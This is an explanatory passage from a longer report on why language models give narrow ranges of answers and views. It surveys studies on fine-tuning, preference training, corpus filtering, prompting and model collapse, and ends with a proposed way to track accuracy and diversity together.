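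Pretraining and later training are also hard to separate, because developers now put many questions and answers written by other models into the later part of pretraining, as Olmo 3's team did with its Wikipedia exercises. A current base model may therefore have learned some of the answers it gives most often from earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting to give similar answers.

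### Can fine-tuning restore variety?

If fine-tuning narrows a model's range of views mainly because the examples are too alike, varied examples should widen it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* by fine-tuning four small models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on people's responses to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group, a survey question and the possible answers.

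They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers match. If a fraction $q_i$ of answers choose option $i$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_i q_i^2.$$

If people divide evenly among four options, two people picked at random will give the same answer 25 percent of the time. If a model divides its answers evenly between only two of those options, two of its answers will match 50 percent of the time. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio of 2, which means the model's answers are effectively spread over half as many options. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

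Before the extra training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 survey answers, all four had ratios within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. But a small amount of training could make the ratio worse. The model that started closest to 1 had its ratio rise to 2.2 on one survey before it improved.

The researchers repeated the experiment with computer programs, comparing the models' solutions with people's. Before fine-tuning, the solutions from the two Qwen models were more varied than those from human programmers, and the solutions from the two Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

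Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models that they call base models, but all four had already been through post-training. The study therefore can't show whether the models lost their variety in pretraining or later, though it does show that fine-tuning can restore it. It measures only narrowing, so it could miss a shift toward particular views.

Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning examples would help much, while Skobelev and colleagues found that such examples solved the problem on surveys. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. Fortier and colleagues added a single unlikely metaphor, which the model then had to produce unprompted. Skobelev and colleagues used thousands of examples and listed every possible answer in the prompt. Instruct's partial recovery in the Olmo 3 study fits both results. Its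 second round of fine-tuning used millions of examples but still left it well short of the base model.

### How preference training enlarges a lead

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when it works exactly as intended. In its standard form, it looks for the answers that people would rate most highly, but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before this stage, $r(y)$ the reward that represents people's preferences, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

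$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z} p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}},$$

where the sum on the bottom runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a model can explain an event in three ways, that people slightly prefer the first, and that $\beta$ is 0.1 (the numbers are invented):

| Explanation | Before | Reward | $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
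| First | 40% | 1.0 | 8,811 | 83% |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 | 894 | 8% |
| Third | 30% | 0.8 | 894 | 8% |

The first explanation's share rises from 40 to 83 percent, and Hill-Shannon diversity falls from the equivalent of about 3.0 equally common explanations to 1.8. The small difference in reward has a large effect because the formula divides it by 0.1 and then takes the exponential, which multiplies the first explanation's odds by about 7.4. With a stronger penalty ($\beta$ = 1), its share would rise only to 45 percent.

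The formula doesn't always increase the probability of the answer that was ahead. If all three rewards were equal, nothing would change. If people preferred the second explanation by the same margin, it would rise from 30 to 76 percent and overtake the first. Preference training would generally enlarge existing leads only if people preferred the answers that the model was already likely to give.

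Zhang and colleagues found evidence that human raters favour more typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, in which both answers to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a base model assigned its text a higher probability. This held for both base models used to measure typicality.

Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and a bonus for being typical:

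$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p(y).$$

When several answers have the same true quality, the best result simplifies to

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ 0.1, $\gamma$ would be 3, and the first explanation in the example would rise from 40 to 54 percent even if all three were equally good. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Those estimates depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token, so we can't put them directly into the formula to predict how much a particular model will narrow.

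Typical text may also be clearer or better organised than other text that is equally correct, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. West and Potts found a similar preference in a small contest between poems. Readers judged a poem by the base model the most original on each of the four topics, but their overall preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a moderate one with pleasantness (0.34).

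### What remains for reference works to explain

Both explanations can be true. Pretraining can determine which answer is most likely, and post-training can then make that answer even more likely. The number 7 and the metaphors for time both seem to follow this pattern. But Fortier and colleagues found that the most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1.

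Think gives much less varied answers than its base model. This loss of variety comes from post-training and is large for the models in the table, so Wikipedia's weight in pretraining can't by itself explain it. But reference works may still have narrowed the base model's range or influenced which answers post-training favoured.

That influence could tilt the model toward some views without any extra narrowing. For example, a model trained without encyclopedias might divide its answers among three explanations of a war 30, 40 and 30 percent, and adding encyclopedias might change this to 40, 30 and 30. With $\gamma$ at 3, the first explanation's share after post-training would be 23 percent without encyclopedias and 54 percent with them. Post-training would have widened the difference from 10 points to 31, and the encyclopedias would have changed which explanation was most common, but the answers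 would be equally varied either way.

Encyclopedias would add to the narrowing if they turned a near tie between explanations into a clear lead. If a base model's shares were 34, 33 and 33 percent without encyclopedias and 40, 30 and 30 percent with them, the first explanation would end up at 35 percent after later training without encyclopedias and 54 percent with them. A study of base models alone could easily miss the initial six-point difference, but users of the finished assistant would notice its effects.

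Reference works might also affect answers that are already rare. In the formula, an answer that starts with almost no probability stays rare unless its reward is much higher than the others'. If Wikipedia's editors leave out a view and the rest of the corpus barely mentions it, ordinary post-training is unlikely to make it common in the model's answers.

None of these studies tested whether reference works have such effects, because they didn't change the pretraining text. Metaphors about rivers and thieves are also unlikely to come from encyclopedias. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often something appears in the pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict which answers a model will favour. If that also holds for factual and political questions, giving an encyclopedia more weight won't necessarily make models favour its account.

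## What widens the range of claims and views, and at what cost?

A model may omit a view because it never learned that view, or because it learned it but rarely expresses it. Prompts and post-training can help only in the second case. In the first case, the model needs different text, and the encyclopedia is one place to start.

### Filling gaps in reference works

Women in Red is a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia articles about women. The name refers to the red links that mark missing articles. When the group began in July 2015, about 15.5 percent of the biographies in English Wikipedia were about women. Smith reports in *Celebrating a Milestone* that the share passed 20 percent in December 2024, when 408,183 of 2,040,570 biographies were about women. According to Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, the share had reached 20.38 percent by June 2026.

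The share rises slowly because Wikipedia already has so many biographies of men. These figures imply that about 28 percent of the biographies added over those 18 months were about women. If that continued, the overall share would take more than 40 years to reach 25 percent. (The two counts come from different tools, so this is a rough estimate.)

The totals don't show how much of the increase is due to Women in Red. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study that comes closer to showing this, a census of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25 percent more likely to have one. Editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies that had appeared since 2015. Some of those articles would probably have appeared anyway, but the campaign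 seems to have made a large difference in this field.

The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men and had started publishing more recently. The researchers suggest that men now need a stronger research record to get a biography. Alternatively, editors may respond more to press coverage than to research output. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which Bayer and Czarking0 also review, found that press coverage slightly raised the chance of having a biography, while the number of published articles made no significant difference.

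Copying facts between Wikipedia's language editions could add claims to articles. Samir and colleagues' method can show editors which facts one edition has and another lacks. WikiGap, a tool based on it, shows readers of English Wikipedia facts from other editions. But WikiGap doesn't change the articles, so a corpus built from English Wikipedia won't include these facts until editors add them, which requires checking sources in a language they may not read.

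### Changing the corpus

Developers can add local-language text directly. In the experiment by Oji and colleagues, training on Persian web text made a model much better at answering factual questions in Persian. Books and local archives should help most with subjects that have little coverage online, such as the chemist whose only obituary is in print. Developers would have to scan these sources, correct errors and get permission from copyright holders. A small archive would make up a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers might have to repeat it or save it for the last stage of pretraining.

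Another remedy is to filter web pages less strictly. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues loosened the simple rules that remove unusual pages, such as those with many mathematical symbols. Their rules kept 87 percent of the documents, while the usual ones would have kept 33 percent. They then filtered further, removed duplicates, and sampled documents using a score weighted 60 percent for usefulness and 40 percent for diversity. The diversity part favoured documents unlike the rest of the corpus.

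They then trained identical models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. The table compares the models' average scores on ten tests with the corpora's diversity of broad topics.

| Corpus | Topic diversity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| DataComp-LM | 19.8 | 46.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 45.7 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 45.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 44.3 |

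The narrowest corpus produced the lowest score, so a wide range of topics evidently doesn't have to make a model less capable. But CuraWeb covered a slightly narrower range than DataComp-LM, so a wider range can't explain its higher score. The last two steps in building CuraWeb, a filter for useful content and the final sampling, reduced its topic diversity from 21.4 to 19.6.

Other experiments disagree about how much breadth helps. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that quality filtering of web pages made models worse at predicting code. Adding code chosen for its diversity partly made up for this and gave the best overall results. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, found that for German, several passes through a small, strictly filtered corpus beat one pass through a larger, less filtered one. A developer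 working in a language with limited text may therefore have to accept a less capable model to keep more kinds of writing.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the sample of good examples used for a filter could change which areas of knowledge the filter kept. Using all the available examples made the filter only moderately more stable, while combining several languages seemed to help more.

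Changing the weight of a source can improve one skill and harm another. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared small models that differed only in their source corpus. The models that were better at judging whether sentences were acceptable were worse at keeping track of a changing situation.

These experiments measured the variety of the corpus or the skill of the model. They didn't count the claims or views in the models' answers, so the benefit for users is still a guess.

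### Keeping variety in post-training

Post-training has a clearer effect on the variety of answers, but undoing that effect can lower their quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model gave 3.15 times as many distinct answers, while the post-trained model's answers scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The quality ratio depends on where the scoring model's scale starts, so these figures don't show that quality changed more than variety. The paper proposes combining the two models to generate answers.

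In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) change preference training instead. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one answer, 20 percent prefer another, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Standard training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

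The penalty does two jobs at once. It discourages answers that the original model found unlikely, and it encourages the new model to spread its answers out. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second job its own weight, $\alpha$. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $s(y)$ is the share of people who prefer it, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, s(y)^{1/\alpha}.$$

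Standard training is the case where $\alpha = \beta$. In the example, raising $\alpha$ has this effect:

| $\alpha$ | Majority's answer | Minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with different values of $\alpha$ and compared it with a standard model at different temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. It also avoided the nonsense that the standard model produced at high temperatures.

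Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best results came from values between standard training and full proportionality. The example stories used an $\alpha$ of 0.2. At that setting, a view preferred by 20 percent of people would appear only once in a thousand answers, so more variety in stories about doctors doesn't mean that minority opinions get a proportional share.

On mathematics problems, standard training worked best for easy and medium problems. More varied answers helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at the hardest school mathematics problems, the new method's success rate was 10 percent higher than that of standard training.

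Keeping every disagreement among raters could also preserve their mistakes. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for the Mistral experiment, and much of this disagreement may have been random error. If so, training that favours the majority removes some of that error along with real minority preferences.

Other methods change the reward. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes one that favours rare but good answers and another that adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary across training examples, so that strong agreement can have more influence than weak or conflicting judgments. A developer can also group raters with similar preferences and train a separate reward model for each group, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Someone then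 has to decide which groups count and how often the model should follow each.

Developers who know what distribution of answers they want can fine-tune a model on examples from it. Skobelev and colleagues did this with about 3,000 survey answers, which brought the variety of the models' answers close to that of people's. The improvement also held for people whose answers they hadn't used in training. They proved that if a model's answers are distributed almost like people's, they must also be about as varied.

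Fine-tuning on a group's own writing may also work better than telling a model to play a member of the group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared the two approaches on 193 survey questions for ten groups, such as conservatives and people from Latin America. For each group, the prompted models never varied their answers to about ten questions on average, compared with between two and three for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning requires collecting enough text from each group, though, and the model may still misrepresent members who write less.

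### Asking for several answers

Retrieval can supply claims that a model never learned, and it raised the diversity of claims by about 70 percent in the study by Wright and colleagues. Prompting can only elicit claims that the model has already learned, but anyone can change a prompt with almost no effort.

Telling a model to vary its answers often fails. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model opinion questions while it played different people. In 57 of 100 combinations of question and person, it gave the same answer all 50 times it was asked. When the researchers asked for a mix of answers, such as 30 percent of one and 70 percent of another, the model gave the same answer almost every time.

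Verbalized sampling avoids this problem by having the model write out a distribution of responses. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and a program can then pick one at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical joke about coffee is always the same, but a typical list of five contains several different jokes. Their method increased diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times, with more capable models benefiting more, and they report no loss of accuracy or safety.

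Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers per question, Llama 8B gave 92 percent of the possible answers under the plain request and GPT-4o gave 93 percent. Under the original verbalized sampling prompt, they gave 89 and 78 percent. Adding probabilities to the plain request improved Llama's results slightly and made GPT-4o's worse.

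A list also lets each user see several views, unless a program picks one answer and hides the rest.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request for a metaphor could make single answers more varied. They compared the plain request with five reworded versions. One told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Each reworded version produced more varied answers than the plain request in 80 to 92 percent of the comparisons, which used three measures of how far apart the answers' vectors were.

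The rewordings had less effect on ideas than on those measures:

- The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent with the strongest rewordings.
- The effective number of equally common ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.
- The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify doubled, from 20 percent to about 40 percent.

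The unclassifiable answers could be original metaphors or confused ones. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their test shows that prompts can make a favourite answer less dominant, but not that the replacements are good. The test still weakens the argument in *Artificial Hivemind* that only changes to training can solve the problem. That argument relied on the failure of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but min-p was no better than ordinary sampling even in the human ratings that its own developers collected.

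### Model collapse and dividing data among models

Variety may be harder to recover if future models train on the output of current ones. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on text from the previous generation and found that rare content disappeared first. They called this problem model collapse. The reason is partly chance. If a claim appears in 1 percent of a model's answers, a sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the claim, and neither can its successors.

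Later work has made collapse look less inevitable. On the web, AI-written text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it, and mixing in human text slows the decline. Filtering may help too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) trained models on each other's output for ten generations. The score for how systematically language expressed meaning ended at 0.48 with a quality filter and 0.31 without one. Removing the same amount of text at random made almost no difference. But that score measures structure, and the filter might preserve structure while removing unusual views.

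Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models could protect each other from collapse. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies of a small model while keeping the total amount of training text the same:

1. They split a collection of Wikipedia text into equal parts that didn't overlap and fine-tuned one copy on each part.
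2. Each copy wrote new text by continuing passages from its own part.
3. They pooled and shuffled all the new text, divided it equally and fine-tuned the copies on it.
4. They repeated the process for ten rounds and measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text after each one.

The single model was best at first, because it had all the data. It stayed ahead for only two or three rounds, depending on the type of model, and then got worse quickly. The group of 16 began with the worst predictions but improved over time.

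Using more copies didn't always help. Averaged over all ten rounds, four copies did best. With a model almost three times as large, the best number was 16. Replacing 10 percent of the AI-written text with original text in each round narrowed the gaps between the groups but had little effect on which number of copies worked best.

The single model did better early on because a fixed amount of data was split among the others. When Hodel and West combined different types of model or added data instead, this advantage could disappear.

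This is good evidence that exchanging text among several models can slow the decline in their predictions. It is weaker evidence about the range of views, because every copy began as the same model and trained on random parts of the same encyclopedia. Hodel and West also used the number of copies as their measure of diversity and didn't count the claims the copies made. A group of models could predict Wikipedia very well while expressing only Wikipedia's account of each subject. To test whether dividing data preserves different accounts, researchers would have to train the models on different kinds of sources, such as newspapers from different countries, and examine their answers.

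### More views or more errors?

A wider range of claims can include more false ones, which is the main objection to all these remedies, but variety can also help people find the right answer. Karouzos and colleagues gave models 16 attempts at each question and took the most common answer. On school mathematics, this raised the base model's score from 56 to about 80 percent. The reasoning model Think gained only 0.4 points, because its attempts were nearly all the same. But Think scored 93 percent on its first attempt, so users who wanted one correct answer would have been better off with the less varied model.

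But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score, because that answer was often the misconception. Narrowing to the most common answer is safest when that answer is right, which developers can't assume.

A second objection is that giving every view equal space can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. Journalists call this false balance. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported on a sample of articles about global warming from leading American newspapers. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes, even though scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

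The same mistake can raise a diversity score. If the evidence and expert opinion support one explanation over another by 97 to 3, answers in those proportions have a Hill-Shannon diversity of about 1.1. A model that divides its answers equally scores 2.0, the highest possible for two explanations, but badly misrepresents the state of knowledge.

This is a problem for training methods that aim to maximize variety among acceptable answers. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) separates answers that satisfy a request from those that don't, then trains the model to spread its probability as widely as possible over the first group. That seems right for jokes, where nobody is misled if an unusual one appears as often as a common one. For explanations of climate change, a developer would also have to decide how much weight each answer deserves.

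Matching public opinion isn't a general solution either. A poll is a reasonable guide to how people rank liberty and equality, but not to whether a vaccine causes a disease. Many political questions involve disagreement about both values and facts. Slocum and colleagues give the example of how best to reduce income inequality, with options such as a higher minimum wage and lower taxes on the wealthy. People's answers depend on what they value and on what they think each policy would do, and the evidence might support some predictions better than others.

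Wikipedia's due weight rule gives views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Models could follow a similar rule for questions of fact and still present minority views with their strongest arguments. The difficulty would be choosing the sources, as it is for Wikipedia.

### Tracking accuracy and diversity together

A developer can avoid rewarding errors by checking claims before counting them. Suppose that three models each make 100 claims about a subject (the numbers are invented):

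| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct true claims | 10, made 9 times each | 10, made 6 times each | 15, made 6 times each |
| Distinct false claims | 10, made once each | 40, made once each | 10, made once each |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Diversity of all claims | 13.8 | 34.1 | 19.9 |
| Diversity of true claims | 10 | 10 | 15 |

Model B clearly scores highest on the diversity of all claims, even though it adds only errors to Model A's claims. Accuracy alone can't distinguish A from C. Identifying C as the best of the three requires measuring both accuracy and the diversity of true claims.

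In practice, a developer could follow these steps after each stage of training:

1. Prepare separate sets of questions with one right answer, with many right answers, and with several defensible views.
2. Sample many answers to each question, keeping the length and sampling settings the same for every version of the model.
3. Split the answers into claims, check them against sources and group those that mean the same thing.
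4. For the factual questions, report accuracy and the diversity of the supported claims.
5. For the disputed questions, report how many of the documented views appear, how many of the views in the answers nobody holds, and how far the space given to each view is from a target set in advance.

Checking the claims is the expensive part, and it can also introduce bias. If the developer checks claims only against Wikipedia, true claims that Wikipedia leaves out will count as unsupported, and training on the results would narrow the model's range further. The developer should also check against books, local newspapers and sources in other languages, and have people review a sample of the rejected claims.

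*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking warning signs that are easier to measure during training: the entropy of the answers, the share of word sequences that are unique and the spread of the rewards. It treats a fall in all three as a sign of collapse. These measures could miss some narrowing, because the wording of Think's stories became more varied while their meaning became less varied. A measure of variety in meaning would also be needed.

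Developers would then have to choose between versions that are more accurate and versions that are more diverse. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give different kinds of answers in response to different markers, evaluates capability and diversity together for this reason. A simple approach is to plot each version's accuracy against the diversity of its true claims and reject any version that another beats on both. The right choice among the rest depends on the use. A medical service might accept only a very small loss of accuracy, while a larger loss could be acceptable in a tool for exploring historical debates if it shows readers which claims are uncertain.
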